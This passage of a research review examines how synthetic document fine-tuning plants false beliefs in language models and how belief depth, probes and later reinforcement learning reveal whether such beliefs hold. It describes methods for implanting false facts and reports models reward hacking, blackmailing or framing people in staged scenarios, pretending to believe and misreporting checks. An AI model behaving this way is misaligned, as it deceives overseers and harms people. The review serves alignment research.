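3. Have a model criticise and revise every document.
4. Put the same short marker at the start of each one, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures help to keep the model from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.
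5. Fine-tune the model to predict all of this text except the marker.

They used 40,000 documents of about 500 word pieces each, which cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. The false fact usually began to appear in the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. Training was much more effective when the documents agreed with the description and stated the false fact plainly, but their realism and the standing of their supposed authors made little difference. The untrained model rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false weakened the effect only for the most implausible facts. A patient who gives up a belief has usually weighed some evidence against it, but the change in the model seems to come mostly from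 repetition, so rehearsal still has to be ruled out as the explanation.

### Three criteria and four kinds of fact

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, including estimates several steps removed from it, and whether the fact survives the model's own scrutiny and other people's objections. They also test whether the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, resemble its activations for ordinary true statements.

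They put 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The facts were of four kinds.

| Kind of fact | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
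| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Expert knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

The researchers compared SDF with two other methods, prompting and editing. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, a recent method of changing parameters directly, and broke each description into single-sentence edits.

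The prompted model is the more useful comparison for judging the tests themselves. A prompt changes no parameters, so the model still has all its old knowledge. If the prompted model passes a test, passing that test is not enough to show that training replaced the old belief.

### Questions several steps away from the fact

To test how far a fact spreads, Slocum and colleagues used practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and questions about consequences, such as safety rules in a bakery. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from a chain of guesses. In one example, the model estimates a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. It has to work out how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, but nobody mentions a baking temperature for cakes.

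Both the prompted and the SDF models applied the false facts in all three kinds of question, though they often failed to apply egregious facts in the practical tasks. A model trained on the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest.

An experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows why these indirect questions are needed. They kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how different the documents were from one another, and the least varied set only paraphrased the original description. Variety had little effect on performance on direct questions, but models trained on varied documents did much better on indirect ones. Two models can therefore give the same answer about the temperature of an oven but differ a good deal in what else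 training changed, and we would miss this difference if we asked only about the temperature.

The scores need careful interpretation because another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded answers it classed as ambiguous. If 40 of 100 answers fitted the false fact, 10 fitted the true one and 50 were ambiguous, the reported belief rate would be 80%, although the false fact clearly shaped only 40 answers. The results for events after the training data ends are also hard to interpret. The unaltered model already favoured many of the false versions because the true events were surprising. It also declined to answer about half of the direct questions about these events, while the fine-tuned models declined 20%.

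Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) can change a model's direct answers without affecting related tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares SDF with fine-tuning on political conversations. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations shifted models' answers to political questions. The shift weakened as the questions moved further from politics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of answers about those subjects, but the change did not extend to loosely related questions or practical tasks.

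This need not contradict the bakery results, because the tasks place different demands on a belief. Code for an oven has to contain some temperature, so a model with the false fact will show it. Someone who learns about factory farming can still order the chicken, because the facts alone do not settle what to do. The training also differed in format as well as content. Conversations resemble the later tests more closely than documents do, which could help the political training to spread whether or not preferences go deeper than facts. However, Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations could implant facts about as well as documents, provided that the model learned to predict both speakers' words. A fair comparison would put the same preference and the same fact into both formats.

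### Scrutiny and argument

The prompted models did much worse when the false fact was challenged. Slocum and colleagues challenged it by telling models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

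Prompted models often gave the fact up. SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model with details from the documents. Egregious facts were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Probably neither answer alone shows what the model believes. Training changed how it solved problems but not how it judged the law, which looks a lot like a rehearsed response.

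A fact's initial plausibility predicted much of the outcome. For most measures, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts.

Longer reasoning did not weaken the implanted facts either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, on six of them and then had it reason for up to about 1,200 word pieces. In one case it wrote about both temperatures, including that 350°F is the common advice, and still answered with the implanted 450°F. But models switched between the false claim and the true one during their reasoning in no more than about 10% of cases, in either direction. Because longer reasoning rarely changes a model's answer, whether the model starts out right or wrong, this test cannot show much about how firmly it holds a particular claim.

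Firm resistance to counterarguments also does not necessarily mean that a model holds an implanted fact the way it holds ordinary knowledge. In a patient, clinicians regard a conviction that survives all contrary evidence as a delusion. The debate would be more informative with a control in which the second model argues just as hard against true facts that the first model learned in its original training. If the first model gave up both kinds of fact about equally often, the implanted fact would be behaving like the others. If it defended the implanted baking temperature harder than the boiling point of water, training would have produced a belief more resistant to argument than an ordinary one.

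### How a linear probe works

Activations offer a way to look for a belief without relying on what the model writes. When a model reads a statement, each of its layers turns the text so far into a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one property from such a list, in this case whether the statement is true:

probability of "true" = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

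Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect activations for many statements they know to be true or false, then adjust *w* and *b* until the formula sorts the statements correctly, leaving the language model unchanged. They then apply the probe to a statement that was not used in training.

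An invented example with only three activations shows both the method and its main weakness. The constant *b* is zero.

| Statement | Activations | Probe A, weights (1, −2, 0) | Probe B, weights (1, −2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 2, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F, before fine-tuning | (1, 1.5, 0) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F, after fine-tuning | (3, 1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.12 |

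According to probe A, the model represented the statement as false before fine-tuning and represents it as true afterward. Probe B, which gives the third activation a large negative weight, still classifies the statement as false. Both probes sort the sentences about Paris perfectly, so those sentences can't show which probe is right. If the third activation is related to doubt, probe B has detected that the model still doubts the statement. But the activation might only record that the claim came from documents with an odd style, in which case probe B has detected the style.

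### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe, like probe A, on 200 general-knowledge questions. They applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact, one true and one false, and counted a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. SDF succeeded in most cases, but not for the most egregious facts.

Prompting a model to accept a claim also made it pass the standard probe. But prompted models dropped those claims when challenged, so it is hard to argue that they had come to believe them. The probe may respond to what the current text treats as true, which a persuasive prompt can change for the length of a conversation. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that training has replaced a belief.

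Their stricter version, which they call adversarial probing, works more like probe B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because the training set now included implanted falsehoods labeled "false", the probes would pick up anything in the activations that distinguished those falsehoods from true facts, as long as it also worked on a new subject.

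These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the events dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated earlier. For the events they missed, no general feature in that layer separated the false claims from true ones.

The probe may flag a fact as false because of marks left by the training method, even if the model believes the fact. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe partly tracked how normal a text seemed and whether it described a hypothetical situation. The probe's training set included implanted true facts to limit this problem, since a probe that merely detected synthetic training would wrongly flag those too. Without those true facts, the probe flagged more of the events from before the cut-off.

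When the probe misses an implanted falsehood, the model may still represent that claim differently from true ones. Leaving out one subject at a time tests only for a sign of falsehood that all the implanted facts share. For example, a probe trained on the 59 other subjects could not learn a difference that appears only in the model's claims about golf.

### What a model encodes and what it uses

Even if a probe reads the right information, the model may not use it. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines these two questions separately for a different kind of belief. It studies models that recommend flights to a user. Over five rounds, the model sees which of three flights the user prefers and has to infer how much the user cares about price, departure time, duration and stops.

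One version of Gemma-2 9B was fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal statistical adviser, which makes the best possible inference from the user's choices so far. Another was fine-tuned on the user's actual choices. Probes could decode beliefs about the user's preferences from both models, but more accurately from the first.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then overwrote the encoded belief by replacing part of the activations with the average pattern for, say, a user who wants cheap flights. They checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. A model that ignored the new pattern would score about 0.5. They also put the belief decoded by the probe into the ideal adviser's formula to see which recommendations that belief would have supported.

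| Measure | Trained on the ideal adviser | Trained on actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the ideal adviser's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| The same, when the formula uses the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy after overwriting the belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The model trained on actual choices encoded more about the user than its recommendations reflected, and changing that information barely affected what it recommended. The other model used nearly all the information the probe could read, but even in that model the belief was still readable in the upper layers, where overwriting it had no effect.

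The gap between 0.77 and 0.52 reflects differences in the quality of the patterns the researchers inserted, as well as in how the models used them. When the researchers put the first model's patterns into the second, the second model's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They had to change 33 positions in the text and eight layers at once to get an effect, so the belief is not stored in one place.

The models formed these beliefs during a conversation, and facts learned from synthetic documents may work differently. But the distinction between representing a belief and using it applies to any probe. A probe can correctly show that a model represents 450°F as the right temperature even though the recipe the model writes depends on something else. Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their four criteria for a belief-like representation, and a researcher has to intervene on the activations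 to test for it.

### Pretending to believe

Measurement may be the main obstacle in this field, and training the easier part. A language model's belief shows up as many tendencies that usually occur together, and there is no single place where a researcher can look it up. A model that is simply told to pretend it holds the belief can imitate many of these tendencies.

Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend to believe a false fact. It scored well on open and multiple-choice questions about the fact, but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Telling a model to scrutinise its reasoning does not reliably expose pretence, however. With a differently worded instruction to pretend that honey spoils, the same Llama model scored 100% on four common measures of belief, and still scored close to 100% when further instructions urged it to doubt the claim. Since a model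 that is only pretending can score this high, a high score on these measures cannot show that another model is not pretending.

One possible way to tell whether a model believes a false fact or is only playing along is to make playing along dangerous. A user could describe a plan that would be safe if the false fact were true and dangerous otherwise. Developers train models to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending should stop and warn the user. This test can give the wrong result in two ways, since models sometimes stay in a role even when the result is harmful, and a cautious model might give the warning even though it believes the false fact.

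One experiment suggests that synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) does something other than teach a model to pretend. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations in which a system prompt said that the facts were false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model stopped giving the false answers. After ordinary SDF, a model gives the false answers without any such instruction.

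When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check that too. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) count a fact as absorbed only if the model acts on it and never credits it to the prompt, in either its reasoning or its answer. A model that writes "the provided facts state that…" in its reasoning and then gives the false answer fails the test.

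They needed this rule because their method puts the fact in the prompt. They fine-tuned one model on synthetic documents about many false facts, placing each fact in a labelled slot before its documents. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that slot as its own knowledge. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers to simple questions that passed the test rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. None of the test facts had appeared in training, although they came from the same generator as the training facts.

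The rule makes the largest difference for the biggest model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 facts or more, the model acted on about 90% of the new ones, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of answers. Someone who looked only at the final claim would have concluded that the model had absorbed the facts very well, when most of the time it was following what it had read.

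A speaker can credit a source for a claim and still believe it. A woman who says "I read in the paper that the bridge is closed" normally believes it and takes another road. Sutradhar and Roger found that models were especially likely to credit the prompt for events after the end of their training data, which is reasonable, since the prompt was their only source. The judging is also imperfect. One answer that passed contains the phrase "as per the given account" in its reasoning, apparently because the question had asked for an answer "based on this account".

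A larger problem arises when developers train on the measure. Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt. Scores rose, and on some tests came close to those of ordinary SDF. But as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the model may simply have learned to leave out the phrase that counted against it. Therapy trials face the same problem when a patient has learned which answers sound recovered.

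They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they point towards, to measure how strongly "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar words came up while the model answered. A false fact in the prompt clearly evoked these words in the original model, but in the trained models it did so no more than a true fact would. In the control condition, a model trained with SDF on one false fact still showed the words for other false facts, so its training had not just suppressed them in general. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, though a model could represent doubt in a form these words do not capture.

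Models trained with the slot still held the claim less firmly under pressure than their other results might suggest. When a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong, they gave it up more often than models that had gone through SDF on that one fact.

### Neighbouring beliefs and general damage

A trained belief counts as deeper the more it affects a model's answers to related questions, whereas training is specific only if it leaves unrelated beliefs unchanged. A good test therefore needs both related and unrelated questions, as it does in therapy. For example, training a model on the baking temperature should change what it says about ovens but not what it says about sloths.

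Small experiments with two Llama 3 models show that the effect of SDF on related beliefs, compared with its effect on the trained ones, can vary. The experiments used probes to estimate how probable each model considered a statement. After SDF on false baking advice, the estimated probability in the 3-billion-parameter model rose by 0.53 for the trained claims and 0.27 for related claims. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose by 0.38 for the trained claims but did not rise for related ones (−0.02). More of the smaller model's unrelated beliefs also changed, so part of the rise for related claims may have been a general shift. These figures are rough because there were only 20 statements of each type.

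In the same experiments, training on false facts weakened the model's general distinction between true and false statements. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average probability was 0.88 higher for plainly true statements than for plainly false ones. After SDF on one of three false subjects, the difference was 0.67 to 0.78. Fine-tuning on neutral dialogues left it unchanged, but fine-tuning on mathematics reduced it to 0.75. Falsehood is therefore not the only possible cause, and an unfamiliar kind of text may be enough.

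Sutradhar and Roger report a related side effect. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. Models that had gone through SDF on a single fact lost much of their ability to tell real from fictional, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. If a model has become more likely to accept any claim, its agreement that cakes bake at 450°F is weaker evidence that it holds that specific belief. The signal detection measures used for fake headlines would help, because they separate a change in one belief from a lower threshold for saying "true".

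### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training a model on one subject can also make it bring up that subject whatever the conversation is about. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that an advisory committee had unanimously backed the ALS drug Relyvrio. Without the marker and the added web pages, models trained this way sometimes raised their subject when asked about something only distantly related, such as how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. This could be mistaken for deep integration of the belief. A model that mentions high oven temperatures in a bakery's budget may have inferred that they affect the budget, or it may tend to mention them everywhere.

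To tell salience from doubt, Slocum and colleagues told some models that their recent training had contained false information and told others that the information had been true. They asked both groups what the information was, and both named the implanted subject about equally often. So a model may pick out its implanted fact as the likely falsehood because that fact comes up most easily, not because the model doubts it.

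Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. For each pair, they averaged the difference in activations over the first five word pieces of 10,000 ordinary texts. When they translated this difference into words, many of the words came from the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning documents.

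They then gave these results to an investigating program, based on GPT-5, that had not been told what the models had learned. With five questions to each pair of models, the program identified the broad subject for 91% of them. A version that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Overfitting is the likely cause. Every training document concerns the same subject, so a model can predict them all slightly better by always favouring that subject. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant bias, the three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the bias is harmful outside training. The third had changed so much in other ways that the comparison was unclear.

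This limits how far results from narrowly trained models apply to others. A developer's usual training covers a huge range of subjects at once, and Minder and colleagues found that such broad training left few or no readable traces. A probe that works on narrowly trained models may be detecting the traces that narrow training leaves, and could fail on a model that picked up the same false belief from a few pages among billions.

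Mixing in unrelated text reduces the problem. With one web page for each synthetic document, the ratio Slocum and colleagues used, the investigating program could no longer reliably name the subject in the three small models that Minder and colleagues tested. Extra text can also weaken the trained belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, one web page for every ten documents removed the traces, but the model also gave the false answers less often. To learn whether a training method leaves fewer traces, researchers therefore need to compare models that hold the false fact about equally strongly.

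## Further training as a test of a trained belief

A belief affects what someone learns from later events. Suppose two men each lose a contract. One believes that failing at work makes him a failure as a person, and the loss strengthens that belief. The other concludes that his price was too high. If therapy removed the first man's belief, he should draw the same kind of conclusion as the second man the next time he loses a contract.

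With a language model, researchers can supply the later event by training the model again. They give one copy a belief through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), leave another copy alone, and put both through the same further training. They choose training that should affect a model with the belief differently from a model without it. If the copies then behave differently in situations the further training did not cover, the synthetic documents have affected what the model learned from that training. Learning only to give practised answers to questions about the belief would not easily have this effect.

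Research on unlearning, which tries to delete information from a model, has already used this kind of test. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) used further training to check whether supposedly deleted information would come back. It suggests that changes made by fine-tuning may be fairly superficial and easy to reverse, though it tried only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that further training may give a model knowledge it never had, which could be mistaken for recovered information. Comparison with the untreated copy is meant to detect this.

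### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

The main experiment of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Learning to *reward hack*, which means earning a high score without doing the task, can have a similar effect.

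*Inoculation prompting* is a way to limit the damage. During training, developers add an instruction that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, and they remove it afterwards. A well-behaved assistant might produce hacks if developers asked for them, so the model can learn to hack without becoming worse in general. By the same reasoning, a model that already believed hacking was acceptable should not need the instruction.

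### The Shallow Beliefs experiment

Jose and Stastny (2026) tested that prediction in *Shallow Beliefs*. They generated about 56,000 documents, totaling about 200 million tokens, about a world in which AI developers have come to value reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One is a magazine article dated 2035. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary text.

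Jose and Stastny then gave the model eleven tests of the belief, most of them adapted from Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. The model answered direct questions, worked on related tasks, faced challenges to the belief, and judged hacking outputs from the later training. In all four areas it expressed the trained belief more than the original model did. Unlike Slocum and colleagues, Jose and Stastny counted ambiguous answers in the total.

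Some of the tests measure something slightly different from approval of hacking. One sample question is whether a standards body has published a certain standard, and another is whether large AI companies have programmes for finding flaws in their tests. The robustness tests reused questions of this sort. A model could pass them by retaining the invented history, whether or not it approved of hacking. The judgements of hacking outputs measure approval more directly.

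Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and included a prompt saying that loopholes might exist. They ran this training four times on the document-trained model and five times on the original. They classified a run as a reward hacker if the model learned to exploit the loopholes. They scored misalignment by averaging ten measures, eight from conversations with an automated auditor and two from staged office scenarios in which the model could blackmail or frame someone.

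The four reward hackers that had read the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five that had not read them scored 0.25 to 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gives a difference this large, so p = 1/126, or 0.008. Chance differences between reinforcement learning runs are therefore an unlikely explanation. But the four runs appear to share one document-trained model, so the p-value does not account for chance variation in the document training.

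When Jose and Stastny instead put the approving message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, the original model learned to hack but ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to. This contrast may not hold everywhere, since Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

The document-trained model was already more misaligned before it learned to hack, almost entirely because of the blackmail scenario. Its rate of bad behaviour in that scenario rose from about 0 to about 0.9, which alone adds 0.09 to an average of ten measures. The next table excludes that scenario.

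| Model and later training | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned to hack | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Document-trained model, learned to hack | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |
| Document-trained model, tasks with the loopholes closed | 0.298 | 0.334 | 0.036 |

Learning to hack raised misalignment about four times as much in the model trained on the documents as in the original model, so the documents made the effect worse instead of protecting the model. Hacking appears to have caused the increase, since reinforcement learning without loopholes had little effect (last row).

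### Documents that did steer later learning

The failure might only have meant that documents cannot influence what a model learns from reinforcement learning. To check, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these documents and then taught it to hack as before.

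Neither training on the documents nor learning to hack had much effect alone, but the model that did both gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical judgements clearly more often than the others. This is hard to explain as an answer the model had practised, because the document-trained model did not give such reasons more often until it had learned to hack. It had apparently learned from the documents to associate hacking with consequentialist reasoning, and learning to hack then brought out that reasoning.

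This corpus had 59 million word pieces and the other had 200 million, so there was enough text to create at least one new association.

### What the failure could mean

Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at the scale they tested, can add a new association but cannot override an existing one of similar depth. In ordinary text, cheating on tests presumably appears alongside other bad conduct. On their account, the documents changed what the model said about hacking but left the older association in place.

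The table supports only part of this. If the old link had only survived, the document-trained model should have worsened about as much as the original did. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents *strengthened* the association between hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any protection.

The documents make that plausible because they praise systems that find loopholes and *report* them. In one of the multiple-choice tests, the trained answer is to approve of a system because it "transparently reported" a flaw. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to use loopholes to pass, with no reward for reporting them. A model that had absorbed the documents faithfully could have classed its own conduct as bad. In the consequentialism experiment, the model took on the character that the documents attributed to hackers, and here it may have taken on the character of a system that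 doesn't report the loopholes it uses. However, the document-trained model rated hacking outputs more favourably than the original model did, including outputs presented as its own.

Alternatively, the model may have held the belief, but beliefs of this sort may not control emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues discuss one interpretation in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour shifts the model towards a generally bad persona. If so, the shift may depend on what sort of character usually cheats in the model's pretraining text, and hardly at all on whether the model believes cheating is acceptable.

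The inoculation prompt's success seems to count against this, because a favourable view of hacking did protect the model in that case. But one of the two prompts also asked the model to hack, and the other told it that passing the tests was its only goal, so the protection may have come more from following instructions than from any view of hacking. Inoculation can also tie bad behaviour to a context instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the bad behaviour in inoculated models.

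The documents may also have failed to protect the model because there was too little text. They came to two hundred million word pieces, while a model's original training uses hundreds of billions or trillions, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to revert to tendencies they learned there. Too little text would not explain why the documents made things worse, which requires some second effect. Even a mixture with only about 1,500 of the approving documents, in a hundred times as much text, raised the model's misalignment before any reinforcement learning. The harmful effect may therefore need far less text than the protection would.

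### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Three additions to the experiment would help distinguish between the explanations, which predict different results. Researchers could place one of the approving documents in the prompt during reinforcement learning, with no request to hack. They could train another copy of the model on an equal amount of text that discusses reward hacking without approving or condemning it. They could also repeat the original experiment with ten times as many documents.

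| Explanation | Approving document in the prompt | Neutral documents | Ten times as many approving documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief does not govern this kind of learning | No protection | Little effect | No protection |
| Reading about hacking strengthens the bad association | Could go either way | More misalignment | More misalignment |
| The dose was too small | Protection | Little effect | Less misalignment |

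If the emphasis on reporting is the problem, neutral documents might do no harm. Researchers should therefore train another copy of the model on documents in which quietly using a loophole is acceptable.

Measuring the association before the model learns to hack would also help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. If the documents strengthened the bad association, a similar measure might already show the change.

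To test the role of an *existing* association, researchers need a behaviour whose earlier associations they control. They could invent a harmless habit, such as ending every program with a made-up word, and train several copies of a model on different amounts of text linking the habit to dishonest AI systems. They would then train every copy on the same documents describing the habit approvingly, and on the habit itself. If older associations are the obstacle, the approving documents should work less well in the copies trained on more text linking the habit to dishonesty.

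O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new symbol with no prior associations to a model's vocabulary, and trained the 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in the context the symbol marks. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the symbol in the prompt, and tested it without the symbol. The model behaved badly on 17% of tests outside the advice domain, compared with 41% for a model given the same prompts but not the documents.

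Documents can therefore limit emergent misalignment when they attach it to something new, which fits Jose and Stastny's distinction. Their content explains only part of the benefit, because documents in which the symbol made a model talk about baking also helped somewhat. The misalignment was also not fully confined to the symbol, since telling the model it was in "quarantine mode", without the symbol, raised the 17% to 37%.

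O'Brien and colleagues also varied the amount of text. Ten million word pieces of these documents had little effect, 300 million worked best (19% in this series), and 1.8 billion worked less well (26%). Jose and Stastny would therefore need to try a range of amounts, not just one larger amount, to find out whether they used too little text.

### Three studies of midtraining

Midtraining is a stage between a model's general training on text and the later training that makes it an assistant. Developers hope that training on suitable documents at this stage will influence everything the model learns afterwards. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether it does, largely because they tested different things.

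*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, reports the most favourable result. As Jose and Stastny describe it, the documents linked unrelated traits, such as a preference for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training the model on one trait then brought out the other. This closely resembles the consequentialism experiment, and Li and colleagues did not try to break a link the model already had.

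OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Korbak and colleagues, is more sceptical. They trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the right action, a second copy on documents in which AI systems choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding.

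On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AI systems and the copy that had read about bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about bad AI systems did best. In tasks where the model acted with some independence, the three had similar averages.

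If both of the opposed sets of documents improve behaviour, the improvement cannot come from believing that AI systems behave well. OpenAI suggests that alignment had become more salient to the model, and notes that the documents might also have made it better at recognising tests. Jose and Stastny had no opposed set, so they cannot tell how much of the harm came from the approving message and how much came simply from reading about reward hacking.

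In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-Tuning*, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger tried to limit the emergent misalignment that can result from training a model to help with every request. According to Jose and Stastny, they combined SDF with example conversations based on a constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Adding SDF did not improve alignment, and models trained with it showed more misalignment under particular cues than models trained on the conversations alone.

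In both of the less favourable studies, training on documents about good conduct did not reliably produce it in situations unlike the documents. But OpenAI's later training had little to do with the documents' subject, so that study mainly tests whether an effect lasts. Li and colleagues trained one half of a link and looked for the other half, which tests whether the link guides new learning. Khursheed and colleagues, like Jose and Stastny, wanted to stop a generalisation that models already tend to make. Success at guiding new learning is therefore consistent with failure to stop an existing generalisation. All of these results are compatible with the idea that new associations are easier to add than old ones are to remove, but they do not establish it, because the studies also used different models, documents and training methods.

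### When later training is a fair test

The later training must not itself teach the model to abandon the belief, because losing the belief would then not show that the original training had failed. Similarly, if a man becomes convinced that he is a failure after losing his job, his savings and his marriage, that does not show that his earlier therapy did nothing.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that documents used in earlier training shaped which motive models acted on after further training. The models assigned trading jobs to ships' crews. The researchers first trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both groups on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew, so the examples fit either motive.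 When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. After this, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a questionnaire would have missed the change. The low figure does not show that the first belief was shallow, because the model had just seen 164 examples of what its trainers wanted.

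The method of later training also matters. In another model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after supervised training on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, so their two models did not learn from the same text. The document-trained model also began to hack sooner. Jose and Stastny reply that both models eventually hacked almost all the time and that misalignment stopped rising once they did, so a difference in the amount of hacking is an unlikely explanation. Training both models on one fixed set of hacking examples would also remove differences in content. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to do this in *An Emergent Mirage*, where they found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive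 to superficial features of the training data.

Passing the test does not prove belief either. About half of Baines and colleagues' documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the charter, which closely resembled the later task. In a smaller model, the full set of documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%. An equal amount of text that described the charter without worked examples raised it only to 37%. Most of the influence on later learning therefore seems to have come from examples the model could imitate, and learning from such examples is hard to distinguish from rehearsing the task.

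## Developers' checks on whether a correction holds outside the test

Developers of language models have to decide whether a correction has worked before they have seen much of the model in use. They usually want to remove a tendency to act in a certain way rather than a belief about a fact. For example, a developer might train a model to stop claiming that it has checked its work when it hasn't. If the model then reports honestly in a hundred trial tasks, the tendency may be gone, or the model may only have learned to report honestly in trial tasks.

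OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three kinds of check: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which an investigator looks for failures. These checks differ in which explanations for a result they cannot rule out.

| Check | Main strength | What else could explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Every model gets the same tasks, so a relapse is easy to see | Practice on similar tasks, or recognition of the test |
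| Monitoring | The tasks are real, or close to it | Few occasions for the behaviour, or a monitor that misses it |
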